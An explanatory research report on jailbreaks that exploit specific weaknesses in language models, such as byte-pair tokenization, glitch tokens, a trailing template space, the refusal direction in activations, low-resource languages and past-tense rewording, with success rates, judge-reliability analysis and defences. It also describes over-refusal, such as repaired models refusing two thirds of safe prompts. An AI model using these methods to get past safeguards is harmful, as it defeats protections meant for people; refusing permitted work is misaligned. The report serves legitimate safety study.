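# Jailbreaks built on specific weaknesses in a language model's training data and design

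## What a jailbreak is and where a model can be weak

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and appending it. Companies build chat assistants on such models and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Most published jailbreaks are general tricks of wording, such as presenting the request as a scene in a play, which users try on whatever model is available. A targeted jailbreak is built on one identified weakness in the training data or design of a particular model or model family.

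Researchers also call an attack "targeted" when it drives a system to a specific output that the attacker chose in advance. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) searched for text that, when appended to a harmful answer, would make a harm-detecting classifier give the verdict "No". The search succeeded on 21 of 30 answers without any theory of where the classifier was weak. In the rest of this report, "targeted jailbreak" means a jailbreak built on a specific weakness.

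### How developers make and serve a chat model

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. The developer makes the list before training the model, so some tokens may hardly ever occur in the training text. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of jailbreaks by Zhou, Sun and Meng, mentions these under-trained "glitch tokens" as a flaw that early researchers used to disrupt a model's output.

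*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, pretraining, in which the developer cuts off passages from a vast body of text and trains the model to predict the next token. Much of the text comes from the internet, and the model learns its biases and abusive language along with its grammar. The resulting base model has learned broad patterns of language but no rule about what to refuse. It has also learned minor languages, codes and file formats that nobody listed, and any of these may offer a way around later safety training that covers a narrower range of text. Because anyone can post on the internet, an attacker can also plant text there for a future model to learn from, which researchers call poisoning.

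The developer then trains the base model on answers that paid workers wrote to sample requests, which teaches it to behave like an assistant. Next, people compare candidate answers, and further training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Its data are much smaller and less varied than the pretraining text, so they don't cover every kind of harmful request. Safety training also gives the model a tendency to refuse that can conflict with its tendency to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit that conflict.

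A finished chat model still reads one long string of tokens. The chat template, a fixed format with special marker tokens, shows which part is the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), which is the user's message and which is the model's earlier answer. People using a chat website don't see these markers. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that vendors stop users from inserting tokens into the model's part, whereas someone who runs a model on their own machine can put any token anywhere. The model is weak here because it relies on the markers, and on habits it learned around them, to tell a user's words from an operator's. It may therefore give text that imitates a marker more authority than the writer has.

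Most models write an answer from left to right, one token at a time, and nothing in the procedure makes them go back and reassess what they have begun. Zhou and colleagues call this weakness prefix dependency. Other designs give attackers different features to exploit. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a diffusion language model fills in many masked positions of a text in parallel.

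The company that serves a model may use safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but frustrates more honest users. Classifiers can also fail when the main model understands something they do not. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observed in *Jailbroken* that a filter unable to decode a cipher cannot flag a request written in it.

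### What the attacker gets, and what the attacker can see

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by sending a modified version of it. They don't score whether the answer is correct. For example, if a model trained never to give away the ending of a certain detective novel responds to an attack by naming the wrong murderer, it fails the safety test even though the attacker has learned nothing useful.

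A jailbreak that gets only this ending out of the model is narrow. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, here every ending in the library. Anthropic uses breadth as one axis of a draft severity scale and considers universal jailbreaks the most concerning. It also describes a "minor" kind that unlocks only the probably harmless requests inside the safety margin. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant, and it aims to keep the jailbreaks that succeed narrow. Whether a jailbreak is targeted is separate from how broad it is. For example, a forged marker in the chat template might unlock every ending, while a planted document might unlock only one.

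The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the attack's breadth. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as Wei and colleagues did through a chat interface. With white-box access, an attacker can also see the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. An attacker may also build an attack on an open model and use it on a closed one, which is called transfer if it works.

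### How tries and judges change an attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it gets the model to answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests rather than attack attempts. If an attacker tries fifty times on one request and succeeds once, that request counts as a full success.

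Suppose the model gives away the ending in 5% of attempts, for each of 100 novels. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

One try per novel then gives a rate of 5%, ten tries give 40% and fifty give 92%, all from the same model. This effect has distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which a new method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 sampled answers per request in which to succeed, while the older one had only one. Chouldechova's team also sent 160 published test requests to another Llama 2 model fifty times each, with no jailbreak and with sampling set to be very random, and got a rate of 83%. That rate is partly due to the requests themselves, some of which no reasonable policy would forbid.

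The judge's mistakes distort the rate as well. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, but catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second. False alarms add up when each request is tried more than once. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals, then over ten independent tries per request, it will count about 18% of requests as successful attacks even if the model refuses every time.

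Gao measured how far real judges diverge by giving four of them the same 596 answers, which human annotators had already labelled. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that the human majority agreed with, and recall is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge caught. The last column gives the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from those figures.

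| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, as grader | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as grader | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as grader | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three graders are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the spread probably overstates the problem with the best judges, but better judges still have it. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three expert annotators on 88% of cases, while a judge taken from an earlier attack paper had a false positive rate of 23%. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports a gap of about 30% between two recent purpose-built judges on the same models. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of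 Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success when only two labels are available, while a stricter scorer would count it as a failure.

Judging errors are especially likely with targeted jailbreaks, since strange inputs tend to produce strange outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds judges unreliable when the kind of attack changes. A twenty-point difference in success rate between two papers with different judges is therefore weak evidence that one attack works better, while a jump from 2% to 90% within one study, with the same judge and the same number of tries, is much harder to attribute to judging errors.

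### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Explanations of why jailbreaks work usually start with a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, which proposed two failure modes of safety training. They call the first competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two aims. In the detective-novel example, the user asks for an answer that opens with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and after that opening a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

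Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attack testing) and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt used the agreeing phrase and 6% when it used a plain greeting instead. A second attack, which forbade the usual refusal phrases, got 25% compliance, and a control version with the rules reversed got 0%. Each answer changes the rate by about three percentage points, so small differences mean little, but compliance was lower in both controls.

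Mismatched generalization is the other failure mode. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model can be competent in areas where it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Requests in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. They succeeded only 3% of the time on the older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64 and gave unclear answers 91% of the time. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

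Their results also show the limits of training a model against one kind of attack. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3, whose developer had apparently trained it against harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless control question in the same role-play format. Yet on both models, at least one of 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests, though counting the best of 28 tries inflates the success rate. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest. The explanation was also a hypothesis from the beginning, since nobody outside the two companies could inspect the training data.

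Later taxonomies kept the two causes and added to them. Peláez-González and colleagues added lack of robustness. Unlike mismatched generalization, which concerns areas that safety training never reached, lack of robustness concerns areas that it covered with too few examples, so a small change to the input can make the model's safeguards fail. They also included a class for attacks that combine causes. Zhou and colleagues sorted 43 methods from 36 papers by the phase in which the weakness arises. Training leaves some areas thinly covered and gives the model human habits, such as deference to authority, that an attacker can exploit. Generating an answer adds two more weaknesses, prefix dependency and limited attention, which long or cluttered inputs dilute. Each type of weakness has a matching fix, such as safety data in more languages for the thinly covered areas or checks during generation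 for prefix dependency.

Zhou and colleagues see it as an advantage that their scheme is based on features common to transformers, the design behind most language models, rather than on the traits of any one model. But this also limits how well the scheme describes targeted jailbreaks. None of its four types includes text that an outsider plants in the training data, and none singles out a particular model's tokenizer or its division into experts. Even with a taxonomy that includes thinly covered areas, an attacker, or a developer who wants to find them first, still has to work out where they are in a given model.

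### The refusal direction

With white-box access, researchers can examine what happens inside a model when it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At each layer, a model holds an activation for every token, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this for every layer and for each template token after the instruction. They then kept the difference that controlled refusal best on a separate set of examples, and its direction is the refusal direction.

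Scaled to length one, it becomes a unit vector r̂, and the strength of refusal in an activation x is the projection of x onto it:

r̂ · x = r̂₁x₁ + r̂₂x₂ + … + r̂ₙxₙ

In two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (2, 1). The projection of x onto r̂ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × r̂ from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r̂ is zero, so this removes the refusal component and keeps the rest of the activation.

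When Arditi and colleagues removed that component throughout a model, it stopped refusing many harmful requests. When they added the vector to harmless requests, models refused those too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. With the component removed, Qwen 7B complied with 79% of 159 test requests, while Llama-2 7B complied with 23% under its default system prompt and 80% without it. The removal barely changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that safety training had added refusal but left the models' underlying abilities intact.

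Researchers also use the direction to measure the effect of jailbreaks that work through the input alone. Arditi and colleagues tested one string of optimized gibberish on one small model. Added after a harmful request, it lowered the activation's projection onto the direction to the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same measure on newer models in the form of cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation.

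The claim that a single direction controls refusal has less support. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), Kadali and Papalexakis distinguished jailbreak prompts from benign ones by their internal patterns in several open models. They warn that a layer where the two separate clearly isn't necessarily the cause of the jailbreak.

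Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues have since separated the two and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. A low reading along Arditi's direction therefore suggests that the model will comply, but we can't tell from it whether the model recognized the request as harmful.

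## Requests split into unfamiliar tokens

A person can read a word with one wrong letter almost as easily as the correct word, but a language model may receive a completely different series of tokens for it. Attackers can therefore send a request in a form that the model still understands but has not learned to refuse, which is a case of mismatched generalization.

### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

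Most developers build their tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which starts with a sample of text and a list of single characters. It finds the two neighbouring items that occur together most often in the sample, joins them into a new token, adds that token to the list and records the join as a rule. It repeats this, treating each new token as a single item, until the list is as long as the developer wants. To split a new text, the tokenizer cuts it at the spaces, breaks each word into characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them.

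Suppose a very small tokenizer has learned five rules:

1. i + n → in
2. in + g → ing
3. e + n → en
4. en + d → end
5. end + ing → ending

| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ending | ending |
| end1ng | end, 1, n, g |
| en ding | en, d, ing |

All five rules apply to "ending", which becomes a single token. In "end1ng", the digit blocks the first rule, so the second and fifth can't apply either. In "en ding", every letter is still there, but the tokenizer splits the text at the space before it applies any rule, so it can't join "en" to the "d". Real tokenizers usually keep a space with the word after it, which the example leaves out.

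If the model in the detective-novel example used this tokenizer, its safety training would often contain the single token for "ending" but rarely the pieces. But its pretraining data would include many misspelled words, so it might still interpret the request correctly.

### Random changes and many tries

Random misspelling gets past refusal if the attacker tries often enough. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled letters, randomly switched capitals and altered some characters. They sent new versions of each request until one got a harmful answer or they reached a limit of N tries. The attack needs only black-box access. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged.

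The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request to the same Claude model succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 50% with GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9. Both models are now old, but the success rates were surprisingly high for such a crude method.

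Repetition explains only part of the attack's success. Across 500 tries, altered text got 3.5 to 22 times as many requests answered as unaltered text, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern in the versions that worked. When they sent successful versions again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than finding reliable weak points.

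The success rate (ASR) rises with N along a curve that Hughes and colleagues described as a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted for each model. Forecasts of the rate at 10,000 tries, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and proposes a model in which one altered version of a request succeeds with probability

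p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

The number α is the request's own resistance, η is an extra barrier that varies at random from one altered version to the next, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's sampling is. Because requests differ in resistance, the easy ones succeed early and leave the hard ones. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each try and the other half have a 0.1% chance. About 55% of all requests will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries, and about 82% after 1,000. This share rises much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success.

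In Biroli's model, the exponent grows slowly with N, so a forecast from a small number of tries comes out too low. This fits the earlier work, where forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. But Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent each token instead of changing letters, so we can't assume the same curve holds for large commercial models.

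### Why broken words get past refusal

Best-of-N on its own is a general attack, since the attacker doesn't need to know where the model is weak. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) argue that it works because of a specific weakness: BPE breaks up the words that a model learned to refuse, and safety training never covered the broken forms. They tested this on open models from five families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

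The data used for these models' safety training are not public, so Li and colleagues examined three public safety datasets instead: PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They scanned 30,000 examples for inserted spaces, digits in place of letters and irregular capitals, and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To check the scanner, they ran it on 270 prompts they had fragmented themselves. It caught all of those with digits and 99% of those with irregular capitals. For inserted spaces, it caught every prompt with ten insertions, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. The researchers consider this sufficient because the attacks that reliably work use ten or more insertions, although an example in their paper needs only eight. Heavy fragmentation is therefore probably very rare in public safety data, but the scan could have missed lighter cases.

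To measure refusal, they used logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. They compared the scores for the first token of the answer:

gap = highest score of a refusing opening − highest score of a complying opening

A positive gap means the model scores an opening like "Sorry" higher than one like "Sure". For each of 50 HarmBench prompts, a program inserted spaces one at a time, putting each where it lowered the gap most, and stopped when the gap turned negative or after 20 insertions. The program needs access to the model's scores, so someone typing into a chat website couldn't run it.

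| Model | Prompts refused at first | Gap turned negative | Fully harmful answers | Partly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not judged | not judged |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 of 41 | 9 of 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 of 41 | 11 of 41 |

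The refusal signal collapsed on 80% to 100% of the refused prompts. Since the program is designed to lower the gap, these high rates mainly show that the search works, and the answers matter more. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 judged 167 answers from four models and rated 48% harmful (18% fully and 30% partly). In the other 52%, the first token had changed but the answer gave no harmful help. Of all 189 prompts that these four models had refused, about 42% ended in a harmful answer and 16% in a fully harmful one. Gemini received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harmful content or a refusal later in the answer.

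Broken words seem to matter more than messy text in general. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-character replacements on four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point, and the sensitive positions were in the words that made the request harmful. On Qwen-3-4B, Unicode characters that added tokens without splitting words had less than half the effect of inserted spaces.

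They also ran Best-of-N with changes to only one word per try. After 200 tries on Llama-3.1-8B, changing a safety-critical word got 41% of requests past refusal, against 13% for a neutral word. When the researchers checked for refusal phrases, all six models showed a difference in that direction. When Gemini judged the content instead, only four did, so some of the extra answers were probably confused or harmless.

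Safety training seems to create the signal that fragmentation removes. In three model families, the average gap was 1.6 to 2.6 before the developer's chat and safety training and 9.0 to 15.7 after it. There is less evidence that models understand the broken words. When asked what 20 fragmented words referred to, the five models identified 30% to 60% of them.

Earlier work had linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations. Li and colleagues found that roughly the last 30% of layers produce most of the push towards refusal. They then replaced the activations of a fragmented prompt with those of the clean prompt, one layer at a time. On Llama and Mistral, this helped most at layers in the first half of the model, which suggests that the damage begins long before the layers that produce the refusal. The replacement test used only 20 prompts per model, and the margins of error are wide.

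A related attack changes how text is split into tokens without changing any characters. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, but a model can also read other splits, such as "end" followed by "ing" for "ending". *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that models still give meaningful answers to text split in these other ways, but can also give unsafe answers that their safety training should prevent. The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model the meaning of many splits, but the much smaller later training doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests split in those ways. The attack's success supports Li's account, because the spelling is unchanged and so can't be the cause. An attacker has to send token numbers directly, which is easy with a downloaded model, but a service that accepts only text does the splitting itself.

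### One space at the end of the template

Even a very common token can stop a model from refusing if it appears in an unusual place. Lin, Brown and colleagues found this by accident (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). An error in another experiment had left a space at the end of the conversation template, where the model's answer begins, and Vicuna-7B started to comply with harmful requests. The team then tested eight open models on 100 requests from AdvBench, another public set.

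| Model | Attack success rate without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The effect was large on four models. Falcon already complied with most requests, and MPT hardly changed. The judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, but when the researchers read 80 answers, their ratings matched the judge's on 74. The larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco were also vulnerable, at 72% and 93%.

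Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how tokenizers treat spaces. In English text, the tokenizer nearly always joins a space to the word that follows, so a space is rarely a token by itself. The researchers ran the models' tokenizers on 10,000 samples of C4, a collection of web text, and found that a lone space most often came before a number. A model given a lone space may therefore continue with a number, which starts a numbered list instead of a refusal. The models' answers partly fit this explanation. Many models opened with a number when the space was added and none did without it, though the tendency was weaker than in the web text.

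Vicuna and Llama-2 use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. But Llama-2 normally begins every answer with a space token, so it has learned how to continue after a space in that position. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions, but put a space token in front of the samples for one copy. When they added the space to the template, that copy complied with 23% of harmful requests and the other with 99%. This is better evidence than the counts from web text, because the two copies differed only in whether they had trained with the space.

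A user of a chat website couldn't carry out this attack, because the space comes after the user's message, in a part of the input that the server writes. But a developer could easily add the space by mistake when editing a template.

### Glitch tokens

The best-known glitch token, or under-trained token, is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When researchers asked an older OpenAI model to repeat it, the model answered "Distribute".

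Glitch tokens exist because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found tokens in the StarCoder2 models that came from a single file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect. Also, when BPE joins two tokens into a longer one, it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary, even if they now almost never occur on their own.

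Land and Bartolo find these tokens by looking at a model's weights. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in training, its row either stays close to its small starting values or shrinks under weight decay, a common training rule that pulls weights towards zero. A row of very small numbers therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in training.

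Some models use the same table of rows for reading and for writing, and this signal is then unreliable. During training, every token that is never the right answer gets pushed in much the same direction, so the unused tokens end up with similar rows. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that they know to be unused, call the result u, and compute for each token i with row E_i the cosine distance

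C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the token's row points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

They then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. If the model never gives the token a probability of at least 1%, they count it as confirmed. They could check the method on OLMo because its training data are public. The signals from the weights closely followed how often each token occurred in the data. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175.

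Land and Bartolo found confirmed tokens in every open model they examined, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The match between tokenizer and training text made a large difference. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training text, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training text, and it had 178. For closed models, Land and Bartolo could only ask the model to repeat likely candidates. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many, Claude 2.1 failed on some, and the Claude 3 models failed on none.

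There is good evidence that glitch tokens cause odd output, but much less that they help with jailbreaks. Land and Bartolo mention that an attacker might use them to get around a model's safeguards, but they don't test this and instead cite Geiping and colleagues, who found some of the same tokens useful for steering a model's output. A fragmented request works because the model can still interpret it, whereas a glitch token carries almost no meaning for the model and could at most disrupt how it processes a request expressed in other tokens. If the result is nonsense, any judge that only checks for refusal phrases would still count it as a successful jailbreak. The space that Lin and colleagues added is a different case because it is a well-trained token that was rare in that position in the training data.

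### Repairs and what they cost

If the problem is a gap in the safety data, filling the gap should help. Li and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In the runs below, they fragmented half of the harmful training prompts. They then attacked each model with Best-of-N, using 200 tries on each of 200 HarmBench prompts, and counted how many of 250 safe prompts it refused. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of safe prompts refused.

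| Model | Before | After DPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 6.0% / 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 3.6% | 8.5% / 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 6.0% | – | 1.5% / 66.8% |

SFT nearly stopped the attack on Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the safe prompts. Li and colleagues count Mistral as a third success, although its attack success rate fell by less than five percentage points. The space-inserting program's success rate on Mistral fell much further, from 94% to 22% on refused harmful prompts and from 96% to 4% on safe prompts that the model wrongly refused. The training made refusals harder to undo, whether or not they were justified. Qwen-3-4B may be an exception, since only its refusals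 of harmful prompts became harder to undo, but the difference is within the margin of error.

DPO kept the models usable but didn't reliably repair them. Its best result was the seven-point drop on Mistral. When the researchers repeated that training four times on a smaller dataset, changing only the random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 20% to 37%. Three judges also differed by up to 18 points on the same answers, so the small changes in the table mean little. All of these runs trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. Training the whole model might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

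The fix for the trailing space is similarly limited. Training with the extra space cut the attack success rate from 99% to 23%, but punctuation marks in the same position still worked.

Input normalization cleans up the text before it reaches the model. It restored refusal in 60% to 100% of the successful attacks that used digits for letters, and in 75% to 100% of those that used irregular capitals. On four of the five models, it restored refusal in none of the successful attacks that used inserted spaces. A program can turn "end1ng" back into "ending" with a short list of substitutions, but to repair "en ding" it has to identify which spaces don't belong. Unusual splits of correctly spelled text are easier to fix, since the service can turn the tokens back into text and split it again in the normal way. *Adversarial Tokenization* mentions this defence but argues that a full solution may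 require developers to build safety into pretraining.

A separate safety classifier did better than either kind of training. Li and colleagues put Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, in front of two of the models. The attack success rate fell from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, and each model refused only 0.8 percentage points more of the safe prompts. This defense requires running a second model, which here was as large as the one it protected.

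Reasoning before answering also helped some models. The attack success rate against Qwen-3-4B fell from 5.5% to 1.5% on 200 prompts when its reasoning mode was on, and the model often spelled out the broken word correctly before refusing. Instructing models to analyse the request before answering raised Mistral's refusals from 36% to 62% of 50 prompts, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

A developer could prune glitch tokens from the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data and checking for under-trained tokens after small test runs, before the expensive main training. They also suggest filtering such tokens out of the input of finished models. They didn't measure how pruning affects performance or whether it makes jailbreaks harder. Pruning wouldn't stop words from being split into fragments, because the pieces are often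 ordinary tokens, like "end" and "ing", that the model needs for other words.

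## Languages, ciphers and styles missing from safety training

Misspelled words are one case of mismatched generalization. A model learns Zulu, sonnets and codes from web text, but safety examples exist only where somebody has written or collected them. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that nobody can include every rewording of a harmful request, so developers rely on the model to generalize from a few examples of each kind of harm. Researchers have tested how far refusal generalizes by changing only a request's language, tense, style or alphabet.

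### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to GPT-4 once and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. The table shows some of the results.

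| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as answered if any of the four low-resource languages worked. Zulu's 53% is a better estimate of how often a single translation could work. Counted the same way as the 79%, the figure was only 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot, so the number of tries doesn't explain the difference.

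The attack also works only if the model understands the language. GPT-4 refused very few of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. It often named the language or translated the text instead of answering, and it misread some requests, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. Yong and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so they couldn't determine why the attack worked.

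*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) finds that translation alone no longer gets harmful requests past the safeguards of models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Spreading the request over several turns still worked, including in English, where success rates ranged from 53% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% on GPT-4o-mini. Rates were similar in Afrikaans and lower in Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Using human translators raised the rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%, which suggests that poor machine translation had protected the models more than their safety training had. The main weakness of these models, which are no longer new, was multi-turn conversation rather than language.

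### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a gap in safety training within English. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, as questions about the past. In the detective-novel example, "Who is the murderer?" might become "Who did the first readers find out was the murderer?" They tried 20 rewritings of each request and counted the request as a success if at least one worked. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based program scored the answers.

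| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (rule-based judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% |

The judges disagree by up to 36 points. Allowing 20 tries inflates all the past-tense figures, but a single past-tense rewrite succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. Future-tense rewrites, also with 20 tries, succeeded on 61% of the requests to GPT-4o and 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the GPT-4 judge. Some of the effect therefore comes from rewording and repetition, but the past tense adds to it.

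They suggest two explanations. Safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as harmless. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which applies the attack to models that also handle images, partly supports the second. A program that only changed the verbs was much less successful than a language model that rewrote the whole request, so the historical setting probably matters more than the grammar. The attack may be less effective against the strongest models when the attacker has few tries.

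On most models, the attack worked for nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but it worked less often for requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the last three kinds of request contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal.

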